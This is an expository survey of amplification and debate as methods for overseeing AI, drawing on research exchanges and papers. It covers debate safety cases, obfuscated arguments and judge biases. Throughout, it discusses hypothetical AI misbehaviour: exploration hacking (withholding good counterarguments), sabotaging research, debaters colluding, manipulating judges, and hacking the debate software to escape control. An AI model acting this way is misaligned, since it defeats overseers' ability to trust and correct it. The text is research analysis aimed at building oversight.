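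Christiano replied that the first workers don't need to understand users well. He hopes to find a starting point, a "core", that becomes more competent as the tree grows, without performing incorrigible optimization. It would get better at modelling the user, noticing ambiguities and judging when to stop and ask. Early workers would still misunderstand requests, but that would be tolerable as long as their mistakes were not too severe and the workers did nothing to prevent people from correcting them.

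Saunders suggested that people could prepare for the limited set of questions in advance. A worker with fifteen minutes might overlook an ambiguity, but a community of researchers with plenty of time could train the worker to catch it. Dai objected that the workers would then be "human transistors" carrying out someone else's procedure, and that one might as well program a computer to follow it. Christiano saw two advantages in keeping the tree: amplification can speed up a procedure that would otherwise be far too slow to run, and a person can do more with even a small input than any rule that programmers could write by hand.

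Dai later wrote that he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility. Christiano still considered the objection reasonable, though not decisive, and said he had no simple definition to offer. The reply weakens Dai's conclusion, because a worker can misunderstand a user without resisting correction. But it relies on an untested hope that some starting point is both simple enough to fit into small pieces and good enough to grow safely.

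### The same dispute in 2025

The argument resumed in 2025, in the comments on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, an essay by AI safety researcher Josh Clymer. Yudkowsky asked Clymer how people who can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones could come to trust an AI's arguments. Clymer answered with an example much like amplification. Developers train an AI to simulate Yudkowsky doing three months of work. Several copies of this simulation then create one that can do six months of work, which helps create one that can do a year of work, and so on. Twelve doublings would take the simulation from three months of work to just over a thousand years of work.

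Clymer argued that because each step is small, each simulation only has to judge a successor slightly more capable than itself. If errors began to build up, the simulations could try to catch them, for example by creating a varied population of simulations that fail in different ways and can correct one another. He was not certain they would succeed.

A commenter replied that many computations have to happen in sequence, so extra copies cannot speed them up much without an impossible amount of computing power. Letting the copies work one after another doesn't fully solve the problem, because each can pass only a limited amount of information to the next. Having each simulated Yudkowsky do something trivial, such as the work of a single logic gate in a computer chip, would get around both limits. But Yudkowsky's old objection that safe parts do not in general make a safe whole would then apply.

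With larger steps, an individual worker may itself be dangerous. Yudkowsky did not believe developers could successfully train an AI to simulate him without the AI becoming dangerous, because such a mind would already be reflecting on itself. A worker as simple as a logic gate is certainly harmless but understands nothing about the whole, while one that does three months of research might understand enough to keep the tree working as intended but is no longer obviously harmless. Supporters of amplification need a step size between these two that is both safe and useful, and nobody in the exchange showed that one exists.

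Clymer accepted much of the criticism. He agreed that the early simulations might be dangerous by default, and thought preventing this was most of the work people still had to do. He also said he did not expect the scheme he had described to scale safety efficiently, and had picked it because it was simple to discuss. In practice, he expected AI to be trained mainly on tasks with checkable answers, with a little scalable oversight at the end.

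Another commenter argued that a system could fail without any hidden bad intention. A musician who is genuinely nice may still make terrible decisions when put in charge of an economy. Niceness includes many separate skills, and an agent can have the ones its training tested but lack the ones a new task requires. Clymer answered that his agents would follow instructions and would not have to settle new moral questions where the stakes were high. That helps only if the agents can recognize such questions, and a worker who has only one fragment of a task may be unable to.

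### The missing premise

The locality argument needs another premise about how workers split questions. Whenever a tree chooses between possible answers, some part of it must understand the candidates well enough to reject one that scores well for a bad reason. Workers must also be able to find splits that make this possible, even though each sees only part of the task. If this premise held for every question people wanted to ask, combining harmless workers would add no problematic optimization and the induction could continue.

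The prime count meets this condition trivially, because its workers never choose between answers. The best-of-three tree and the tree that optimizes for a guess about the user's values both fail it. Christiano mentioned two possible ways to meet it. One is to require more of each worker than harmlessness, for instance that it also splits questions safely, and to show that every round preserves this stronger property. The other is to change the structure of amplification, for instance by forbidding certain kinds of split.

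The argument for safety from small steps depends on workers communicating only through questions and answers. If they can exchange other messages, restricting what each one reads no longer limits what they know together, much as small disclosures can add up over a debate. Developers who rely on isolation between workers therefore need to check that the workers are in fact isolated.

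## Why would an opponent make debate safe?

The argument for amplification depends on workers never beginning a harmful search. Debate agents may search for anything, including a convincing lie, because Irving and colleagues expect liars to lose. Their central claim is that in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical claim, which may be true for some questions and judges but not others.

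One reason an opponent may make debate safe is that a liar has to make every statement fit whatever the opponent might point to next. Suppose Alice and Bob can see a photograph of a cat, the judge can't, and Bob claims that it shows a dog. Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle in the photograph is the cat's green eye. Bob has to invent something else that is green, such as a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so Bob needs another lie to explain why there is no green there.

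The scoring also favours the agent that refutes. Alice wins if she exposes a flaw in any one of Bob's arguments, even if she ignores the rest, whereas speakers in debating competitions lose points for leaving an argument unanswered. Neither agent has to lie, since both can give the same answer.

If the central claim is true, an agent that lies will usually lose, and training will reinforce honesty because honesty wins. This reasoning has five premises:

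1. The debaters are about equally strong, so neither can tell lies that the other is too weak to refute.
2. The game is zero-sum and the debaters do not collude.
3. The judge can correctly settle the last and smallest dispute.
4. Training reaches an equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy, and stays near it.
5. An agent that is honest in the game is also honest when people use it.

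None of these premises limits an agent's own thinking. Irving and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage and hope that, at equilibrium, the agents will be about as strong as agents trained without safety measures. They admit that defending an answer might take more capacity than knowing it, which would leave debate agents weaker. But looking for objections to one's own answer is a good way to think, and people may not want to rely on answers that no agent can defend.

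### Why one line of argument can be enough

In the vacation debate, suppose the judge can compare any two destinations but has no time to go through a thousand of them. Alice proposes Alaska. If any other destination is better, Bob can name it and win, so Alice can be sure of winning only if she proposes the best one. The judge makes one comparison instead of 999. The other destinations still affect the result, because Bob could have named any of them.

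Real destinations have hidden drawbacks, so the debate needs more rounds, such as Alice's objection about the passport and Bob's reply to it. The debaters leave out other arguments, such as Bali's beaches and Alaska's pleasant summers. If Alice had known a stronger objection to Bali, she would have used it, so when the passport objection fails, the judge can infer that her other objections would probably have failed too. A single path through the tree of arguments therefore provides evidence about the branches that nobody explored.

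The inference is reliable only if Alice plays well. Barnes told Filan that a transcript is evidence for the winner's answer only if the loser would have raised the relevant criticisms. A judge who reads one debate has to assume that every unchallenged statement was correct.

Debaters must also stick to their opening answers. If Alice proposed Alaska, Bob countered with Bali, and Alice then switched to Hawaii, she would lose, even if Hawaii were the best choice, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. This rule wouldn't suit two friends planning a trip, who learn from each other as they talk, but training is meant to produce an Alice who has already considered Hawaii before she speaks. If she could change her answer, Bob would have to start again each time, and a single line of argument would no longer stand in for the whole tree of possible arguments.

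Debate can narrow a long argument to a single step, even when each step depends on the one before. Alice states what she has established halfway through a thousand-step argument, and Bob chooses which half to dispute. If they keep halving the disputed part this way, only one step is left after ten rounds.

### From P to NP to PSPACE

To show how far this method reaches, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm *H*. It reads a question *q* and the debaters' statements, and outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob does. *H* must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". The longer the debate, the harder the questions that *H* can settle:

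| Statements | The answer is "yes" if | Class of problems | Similar training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *H*(*q*) = 1 | P | Supervised learning |
| One | there is an *x*<sub>0</sub> such that *H*(*q*, *x*<sub>0</sub>) = 1 | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| Two | there is an *x*<sub>0</sub> such that for all *x*<sub>1</sub>, *H*(*q*, *x*<sub>0</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>) = 1 | Σ<sub>2</sub>P | Two-round games |
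| Polynomially many | there is an *x*<sub>0</sub> such that for all *x*<sub>1</sub> there is an *x*<sub>2</sub>, and so on | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

If the debate has no statements, *H* has to work out the answer alone. If it has one, Alice can supply a solution that *H* only has to check, such as a timetable without clashes. If it has two, Bob can reply, so Alice needs a statement that survives every possible reply. The simplest vacation debate has this form: there is a destination that the judge prefers to every rival. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that each class in the table contains problems that the previous one lacks.

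The general formula for a debate is

∃*x*<sub>0</sub> ∀*x*<sub>1</sub> ∃*x*<sub>2</sub> ∀*x*<sub>3</sub> … *H*(*q*, *x*<sub>0</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>3</sub>, …) = 1,

where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for all". Irving and colleagues' theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play gives the right answer after polynomially many statements. Their proof cites a textbook result that every PSPACE problem can take the form of such a formula. The idea behind that result is the same halving as in the prime count:

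1. Take a computer whose entire state fits into 100 bits. It has 2<sup>100</sup> possible states, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, so within that many steps it must either finish or begin to repeat itself.
2. Alice claims that it finishes with "yes", and says what state it is in halfway through.
3. Bob chooses the half he disputes. Alice gives the state in the middle of that half, and Bob chooses again.
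4. After 100 rounds only one step is left, and *H* checks whether the computer would really take it.

If Alice's claim is true, she can give the true state each time, and Bob gains nothing whichever half he picks. If it is false, at least one half must contain an error, whatever middle state she makes up, so Bob can always pick a half with an error. A computer with polynomial memory can also find out who wins a debate by trying every line of play in turn and reusing the same memory for each, so debate solves exactly the problems in PSPACE.

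The judge can decide a debate after reading only a small part of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show this in *Debate is efficient with your time*, starting with a circuit, a computation made of simple operations called gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice and checks that gate, which requires reading at most log<sub>2</sub>(*s*) + 3 bits for a circuit of *s* gates, or 23 bits for about a million gates. They then apply the same method to the judge's own computation and show that, for any problem debate can solve, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

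### What the theorem takes for granted

Irving and colleagues describe these results as "analogies only". The first gap between theory and practice is that the theory assumes *H* never makes a mistake. In the prime count, suppose the judge believes that 91 is prime, having forgotten that it is 7 × 13. Alice correctly reports 172 primes. Bob disputes every range that contains 91 until no other number is left, Alice says that 91 is not prime, and the judge declares Bob the winner. Bob wins even though the judge is right about the other 1,023 numbers, because he can choose which number the debate ends on.

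However, a judge does not need to understand everything in a debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. The debaters agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that its uniqueness follows from the statements the debaters agree on. Alice can't go back and dispute one of those statements, because she has already claimed that the *first* mistake comes after them. Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy, and said that only experiments could show whether people judge such disputes well.

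The theorem also assumes the agents have unlimited computing power. In the 100-bit example, Alice has to know the computer's state after about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> steps. At a billion steps a second, computing that would take her about 20 trillion years. Barnes called the assumption "totally unreasonable" in her conversation with Filan. Without it, Bob may know that Alice's argument contains an error but be unable to tell which half it is in.

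Finally, the halving works only for processes without chance. If Alice simulates a random process, she can pick random events that are each plausible but together produce an extremely unlikely result, and Bob will find no single step to dispute. Irving and colleagues left this problem open. They take the theorem to mean that, in principle, what AI systems learn to do could be limited only by how strong the models are and how well developers can train them, and not by people's limited ability to supervise.

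### Matched opponents and stable training

Developers can make the debaters equally strong by using one model for both. Speaking first might still help or hurt an agent, but developers could detect this by counting wins. Irving and colleagues suggest holding each debate twice with the order reversed, or having both agents speak at the same time. They also suggest letting each agent read the other's internal calculations from earlier turns. An agent could then easily tell when its opponent was lying on purpose, though it would still have to convince the judge.

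Debate is zero-sum because it needs Bob to gain when he exposes Alice's lies. If developers instead tried to reward both agents whenever both were honest, the agents might agree on lies that sound consistent, because nobody can define honesty in advance well enough to reward it. Even so, zero-sum scoring alone can't rule out cooperation between two copies of one model.

If agents are rewarded only for winning, one that expects to lose may gamble on a misleading statement that has a small chance of working, much as a Go player who is behind may start a large fight. Irving and colleagues suggest having the judge give one agent a score between −1 and 1 and the other agent the negative of that score. An agent would then have no reason to take a gamble that lowers its average score.

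Training will never reach an exact equilibrium, so safety depends on how agents behave near one. Irving and colleagues hope that such agents sometimes miss an argument but never mislead the judge on purpose, though they concede that this is "far from a solid argument". Training might also go in circles. Once both agents have learned to be honest and to point out flaws, they could forget how to refute lies because there are none left to refute. One of them could then start lying again and win for a while. Having agents also play against earlier versions of themselves sometimes prevents this. The first version of AlphaGo trained in this way and later versions did not need to, but no theory guarantees stability with or without it.

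### Honest agents or caught lies

The same problem is more serious when a lie could do lasting harm. A very capable agent might find words that manipulate the judge into doing something dangerous, or break into the software that runs the debate so that both agents win forever. Irving and colleagues think one short sentence is unlikely to manipulate a person. If the rules keep statements short, Alice will need several, and Bob can win by pointing out what she is doing.

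Such an attack might never succeed, either because the agents stay honest throughout training and never try it, or because debate works well enough for one agent to catch the other's sudden attempt. Developers would like both protections, but Irving and colleagues point out that relying on honesty weakens the protection from debate, since a system that is safe only because neither agent attacks is probably not stable if one does.

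Suppose Alice has truthfully answered 172 in a million debates about the prime count. Bob has lost every dispute, so training has not rewarded him for staying good at finding false counts. If Alice one day answers 173, he may not find the error. A long record of honest debates is therefore weak evidence that Bob would catch a lie.

Developers can get better evidence by making one agent lie and measuring how often the other wins. In their experiments, Irving and colleagues assign one player to lie. This works for false counts, but no one can safely rehearse a real attack on a person or the software. Some successful attacks would be noticeable, for example if an agent suddenly won every debate in which it spoke first. But if the first successful attack let the agent escape control, the warning would come too late to use.

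### From "debate works" to a safety case

Engineers in fields such as defence write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by inventing results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It gets about twelve hours for a task that would take people one or two weeks, then sends back a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. A second copy of the agent advises the researchers but cannot run code.

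The safety case needs four claims, where ε is the highest error rate that the developers will accept in use:

| Claim | Proposed support | What remained unproved in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the agent close to the best equilibrium of the game | Scores stop improving, and the agent has not avoided better strategies | How to show that it has not avoided them; whether ordinary training can find the equilibrium in a realistic time |
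| Near that equilibrium, the agent's error rate is below ε | A proof about the debate rules, and tests of the judges | The proof, the stability of real arguments, and the quality of human judgments |
| The error rate does not rise above ε in use | Debates about the agent's work, with further training on the results | Whether developers can retrain often enough |
| Errors at rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Whether subtle sabotage could build up over many tasks |

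The largest gap is in the claim about training. A model might engage in exploration hacking, which means avoiding strategies that would earn a high reward so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a debater that withholds some good counterarguments to keep people from learning about them. Exploration hacking can look like successful training, because scores stop improving in both cases. One possible test is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she was not holding back. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to get a reliable guarantee, and described their belief that exploration hacking is the main danger as "mostly a hunch".

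The claim about debate relies on an imagined process that follows every possible argument and asks a simulated human judge about every endpoint. This process would take too much computation for anyone to run. Developers would need a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as the process, and separate evidence that those answers are true. The answers may be false even if the proof is perfect. For example, a debater could use a word in one sense in one subclaim and in another sense elsewhere, and a judge who sees only the endpoints might not notice.

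Proofs of the first part have appeared since then, but they require stable arguments. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, explain stability with a claim that is true if most of 99 research papers support it. If Alice says 66 do and the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding one of them by picking at random. If she says 50 do, a single paper that doesn't could overturn the claim, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Their rules let Bob win by showing that an argument is this sensitive.

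*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gave the first such proof a month after the safety case. In its version of debate, Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of picking one to dispute. Three researchers found and corrected an error in the original main theorem's definition of stability, then joined as co-authors. In the corrected version, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly at equilibrium if she can answer the subquestions and her arguments are stable.

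The conditions are strict. For arguments as stable as the one with 66 papers, split through five levels, guaranteeing 95% correct answers requires Alice to meet each condition on all but about 2.4 questions in a million. Training must also come so close to equilibrium that neither debater could gain more than 2.4 millionths of a point by changing its strategy, in a game whose last round is worth up to one point.

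Li and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for the same class of arguments. In their version, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does, while the earlier guarantee covers only the average across questions. They expect this to make training more stable. Bob's chance of finding an error still shrinks with each level. With five levels it is about one in a thousand, so developers would have to repeat the debate thousands of times. Following every branch would mean checking about 9.5 billion endpoints. Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules can do much better if asking for judgments is the only way to learn about human judgment. These results supply the missing proof, but nobody has shown that real research arguments are stable enough for it to apply.

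The last two claims concern whether the agent stays honest after deployment, which Buhl and colleagues do not assume. They would debate every action it takes, retrain it regularly on the results, and debate the finished paper many times. They then assume each remaining error is as harmful as possible, and compare the expected number of errors with the number sabotage would require.

An agent with a low average error rate can still commit sabotage if its errors are concentrated in a few tasks. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions per task and makes an error in 0.1% of them, and that sabotage takes ten errors. The agent averages one error per task, but it could reach that average by making ten errors in every tenth task and none in the others. Developers must therefore keep the error rate low within each task, and stop copies of the agent from coordinating across tasks.

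Correct answers can also have unwanted effects. Buhl and colleagues note that a paper could be misleading without containing a false statement. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gives a mathematical example in which a debater reveals information about an unrelated matter by choosing between equally acceptable statements. The amount of information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even though the judge reaches the right verdict.

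*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally because they are mostly used to justify a finished system, whereas industries with a long record of managing dangerous systems use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Buhl and colleagues' sketch does include training during use, and they intended it partly as a guide to research. They judged that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

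Even a complete version would cover only settings where a few mistakes can't do great harm, because retraining after a catastrophic action would be too late. Where a single action could be catastrophic, Buhl and colleagues suggest having the agent propose many actions and debating them before it carries one out. They expect this to reduce the risk but not remove it.

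## What happens when the opponent cannot expose the flaw?

Debate works only if Bob can show the judge where Alice went wrong. Irving and colleagues proved that he always can by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. OpenAI researchers had people play the game and found that someone defending a wrong answer could often hold out against an opponent who knew the right one.

### How people lied in physics debates

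*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates from the second half of 2019. The two debaters understood a physics problem and the judge didn't. One debater had to defend the right answer honestly, while the other could use any trick to defend a wrong one. A typical question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

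Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Liars ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the discussion away from their weak points. The team therefore made the debaters split their arguments into a few short claims and spend each round on one disputed claim. Liars then exploited ambiguous words. One used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and its air bubble when defending one claim, but only the ice when defending another. Cross-examination helped by letting a debater question a copy of the opponent saved at the moment the opponent made a statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't tell which meaning will help the opponent later.

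Another trick still worked after all these changes. Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She knew that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the liar could use Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that the pressures differed and so the distances did too. The principle also assumes no friction, so this argument had to contain a mistake, but Barnes couldn't find it when she played the honest debater.

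A judge might have preferred the point about perpetual motion, but only by weighing two large arguments against each other. Debate is meant to avoid this by narrowing the dispute to one small claim. Researchers call an argument obfuscated when the debaters know that it contains an error but neither can locate it, as with the argument from Bernoulli's principle.

### One error in a hundred steps

Suppose Alice defends a false answer with an argument of 100 steps, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob is sure that the conclusion is false, but he has to challenge a particular step. If he picks one at random, he finds the error 1% of the time. Repeatedly halving the argument doesn't help, because he would have to guess which half contains the error about seven times in a row, and his chance of success is still about 1%. In the other 99% of debates, the judge sees Alice defend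 a true step and declares her the winner.

The judge learns almost nothing from seeing one randomly chosen step of a 100-step argument hold up. A judge who started out thinking the argument was as likely to be flawed as sound should lower the chance of a flaw only from 50% to 49.7%. A 90% chance of catching a single flawed step would require 230 separate debates, more than twice the work of reading all 100 steps once.

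Bob can tell the judge that there is an error somewhere. But if Alice's argument were sound and Bob were the liar, he would make the same complaint. Whatever rule the judge follows, it goes wrong in one of the two cases:

| If nobody can point to an error, the judge | Sound argument of 100 steps | Argument with one hidden error |
|---|---|---|
| accepts the argument | Alice wins, and should | Alice wins 99% of the time, and shouldn't |
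| rejects the argument | Bob wins, and shouldn't | Bob wins, and should |

The first rule trains agents to hide lies in long arguments, while the second trains them to cast doubt on every long argument, including sound ones.

The debaters' confidence doesn't help much either. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), language models estimated their own chances of winning. Both debaters put their chances above 75% in 61.7% of debates between different models and in 35% of debates between copies of the same model.

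Alice can construct such an argument without knowing where its error is. To defend a false claim F, she picks a statement A that both debaters consider as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, because "A implies F" is false only when A is true. She can then support each assertion in the same way, using a new statement that is about 50% likely. After seven rounds she has 128 statements, one of them false, and Bob has no reason to suspect any one more than the others. Making the debaters equally strong doesn't solve this, because hiding an error can take far less computation than finding it.

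The prime count can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose both debaters know that there are 172 primes up to 1,024, but can count exactly only in ranges of up to 16 numbers and have to estimate the rest. Alice claims 173 and gives counts for the two halves that add up to it. In the best case for her, one count is right and the other is one too high. Bob can't tell which from his estimates, so he has to guess, both here and at each of the next four splits. After that, the halves are small enough to count. He reaches the false count in one debate out of 32. For a range of about a million, it would be one in about 33,000.

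Sometimes the judge could see what Alice is doing. Barnes gave Filan the example of RSA-2048, a very large number whose two prime factors nobody has found. Alice might claim that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above it. Bob can show with a quick test that the number isn't prime, but he would have to find a factor to say which half of her argument is false. His proof is short enough for the judge to check completely. In physics, though, both sides' arguments can be long and confusing. Barnes thought she might notice that an argument about mechanics looked "a bit fishy", but had no idea what a reasonable argument in quantum physics would look like.

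She acknowledged that the team had written and looked over a number of obfuscated arguments but had not shown in a robust experiment that liars can reliably produce them. She still expected the problem to make debate significantly less powerful than they had hoped.

### Attempts to deal with obfuscated arguments

One of the team's rules lets a debater give up a small part of its score to choose which claim to examine next. An honest Bob who knows where the error is will regain those points when he reaches it, while a dishonest Bob keeps losing points and finds nothing. The rule works only if Bob knows where to look. If he has to guess in the 100-step debate, giving up 0.01 points at each of seven halvings and winning one point if he finds the error, he gives up 0.07 points and wins back an average of 0.01.

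Alternatively, the debaters can write out their whole arguments, and a model that imitates the judge can check every step. This works only for arguments short enough to write out, but debate was supposed to handle far larger ones. In complexity theory terms, this method reduces debate from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems where one party supplies a complete proof of polynomial length and a checker that can use random numbers reads it.

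Bob could also argue that Alice's kind of reasoning is suspicious. But his suspicion may come from having solved hundreds of similar problems, and he can't convey that experience to the judge in a few sentences. More recent work, such as prover-estimator debate, is limited to stable arguments. Buhl and colleagues expect prover-estimator debate to return no answer, rather than a false one, when an argument is unstable.

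None of this helps much with knowledge that never came from an argument. A model may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. Neither debater is likely to remember how the rule did on each example, so it would not help much for Alice to claim that the rule did well on each half of the training data and invite Bob to challenge either claim. Barnes thought this kind of knowledge would need a separate method.

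### Judges who reject a true premise

Even when Bob can find the flaw, the judge still has to recognise it. Suppose Alice claims that on the Moon a hammer would land before a feather dropped at the same moment, which the judge already believes. Bob argues from the premise that without air all objects fall equally fast. Even if Alice accepts this premise and disputes something else, Bob may lose because the judge doesn't believe the premise. Irving and colleagues use the term "belief bias" for this tendency to evaluate an argument by whether one already agrees with it instead of by its logic.

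They expect that above some threshold of judging ability, only the strength of the agents would limit debate, but they don't know whether people are above it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of oversight in four games, including debate. Every method succeeded less often as the system under oversight grew stronger. If such a threshold exists, the overseers in those tests were probably below it.

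In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) measured a related bias in 192 people. Each answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, with help from a model they knew was usually right. They answered 71% correctly, slightly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's first answer.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, in effect a one-turn debate. This made them defer less to the model's answer. On average, they multiplied the odds they gave it by about three, compared with about five in the other group. They did better on questions where the model was wrong, but not significantly better overall. In a second study, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were false. The models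 date from 2023. A debate should cause less of this bias if the judge doesn't know which answer the model prefers.

More encouragingly, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested judges on ten scientific and technological discoveries and found that less confident judges benefited more from debate. This fits with belief bias, since confident judges have more to unlearn. The difference between people and models matters because developers plan to use models in place of human judges in most debates.

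Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among judges, giving more weight to better judges, changing the instructions, training people to judge, or at least learning which questions people judge badly. Voting helps only if judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time and err independently, their majority is wrong about 10% of the time. If a shared misconception makes them err on the same questions, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found the same dependence in juries of AI models.

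Barnes and colleagues dealt with premises by telling judges to assume that at least one debater is completely honest, and therefore to accept anything both debaters agree on. They argued that this assumption does no harm at equilibrium, even if it is false. If honesty beats every dishonest strategy under this rule, the best strategy is honest, no matter how badly the judge does when both debaters lie. The rule would solve the problem with the hammer and the feather. But it also makes the judge accept any mistake that Alice and Bob share, and copies of one model may share many. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that common weights and training data may make the outputs of AI systems more correlated than those of human researchers.

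*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a proposal by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, builds the judge's mistakes into the game. Suppose people answer at most 1% of questions wrongly, but nobody knows which ones. Bob may then choose up to 1% of all possible questions and decide how the judge answers them. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any such set of mistakes.

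The proposal is unfinished because it leaves open what the 1% refers to. People might be wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions, but debaters could steer every debate toward strange questions within that 1%. Developers could measure errors on the questions that debates end with, but they would have to assume that people are rarely wrong about those. When a commenter asked how anyone could set the percentage without knowing the right answers, the reply was that developers could sometimes estimate it by giving teams of experts more time. Otherwise, they could raise it until debate stopped being useful and then lower it slightly, which makes the safety margin depend on what keeps debate useful.

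A judge may also be right to accept each piece of evidence but still combine the pieces wrongly. For example, two studies may both support a claim but use the same data, so that together they count for little more than one. Bob can dispute Alice's summary, but the judge must then know how to weigh overlapping studies. Irving and colleagues thought that debate handles evidence perfectly when the total weight is just the sum of the weights of the pieces, and were unsure about other cases. The forum post *automated alignment is harder than you think*, a version of the 2026 paper, still lists combining correlated evidence as an unsolved problem for debate.

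### Opponents who stop opposing each other

Bob may keep quiet about a flaw even if he knows about it and could explain it. Developers might try to make debate less hostile by giving each agent one point whenever the judge believes that both were honest, and nothing otherwise. Suppose Alice falsely claims that there are 173 primes up to 1,024. Both agents get a point if Bob agrees, and neither does if he exposes her.

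Zero-sum scoring restores Bob's reason to expose her, but the agents could still cooperate if misleading the judge would get them both something they wanted. They may also find it easier to coordinate without exchanging messages if they are copies of one model.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) argues for giving both agents a shared goal. In its transcripts of competitive debates, agents gave misleading evidence, made overconfident claims and nearly copied each other's arguments. It proposes instead that each agent fill in what the other has missed and look for weaknesses in its own claims, while a program checks that quotations match the source. In its theory, each agent's reward is how much its statement reduces uncertainty about the right answer. Developers can calculate this reward only if they already know the answer, so the proposal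 doesn't overcome the original objection to rewarding both agents for honesty. Checking quotations would be useful in a competitive debate too.

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) studied collusion outside debate by offering competing agents secret tools, such as a private communication channel. It compares 40 explanations GPT-4.1 gave for accepting the tools with 40 Claude gave for refusing them. Claude often gave the unfairness of secret collusion as its reason. Willingness to collude therefore differs between models, but the explanations don't show what either model would do in a debate with a copy of itself. The study also analyzes the explanations only as language, not as evidence of the models' real reasons.

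Agents can also stop disagreeing without colluding. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, study sycophancy, language models' tendency to be too agreeable, and warn that it can make debates collapse into early consensus. Under the instruction to accept whatever both debaters agree on, a Bob that gives in because it is too agreeable does as much damage as one that colludes.

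### Agents that forget how to refute

If Alice stops lying, Bob may forget how to refute lies, and lying could then win debates again. Practice against older versions of Alice prepares him only for lies she has told before. Developers could also assign one agent to lie in some of the debates. That keeps Bob in practice, but it also trains a model to deceive people.

Training also has to make the agents honest. Barnes and colleagues worried that a judge who rewards only complete honesty would give agents no reason to cut their lies from ten to three. A reader suggested that the more honest of two liars would still tend to win, because the other would usually be caught first. That advantage depends on judges punishing every lie, including lies about side issues that the debaters then dismiss as irrelevant.

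Cross-examination helps Bob expose ambiguity, but it may also add to the instability and make him harder to train. Alice wants her copies to give the same answers as she does, but she doesn't want Bob, another copy of the same model, to predict them. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where teammates lose if they choose differently and can't coordinate in secret. The other team can beat predictable choices, but if everyone chooses at random, teammates match only a third of the time. The researchers thought that such a game has no equilibrium, in which case training would have no stable strategies to converge on.

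### Questions too deep to settle

Some questions are too hard for the agents, or would take longer to debate than the rules allow. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward an agent for admitting this, but only if it can defend the admission against its opponent. Otherwise an agent could answer "nobody can know" to every question.

"AI safety via debate" illustrates the rule with a board game and a debate limited to 100 moves. Alice says that the game will take too long to resolve. The agents then play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question can be answered within the limit. If he doesn't, Alice was right to admit ignorance. She can't prove her claim just by showing that long games are possible. Professional games of Go, for example, rarely last more than 400 moves, although mathematicians have constructed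 ones with more than 10<sup>47</sup>. In the vacation debate, Alice might say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To refute her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska could offset or make hard to compare.

Developers can tell if agents claim not to know the answer so often that debate becomes useless, but they can't easily tell if agents do so too rarely, because a confident wrong answer looks like a confident right one until someone refutes it.

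Bob could also respond honestly to an obfuscated argument by pleading ignorance. He would say that neither debater can settle the matter, and the judge would call a draw. A draw is better than accepting a false answer, but it lets dishonest debaters block true ones. Barnes told Filan that the team worried about forced draws as much as about dishonest wins, since a debate that always ends in a draw is useless.

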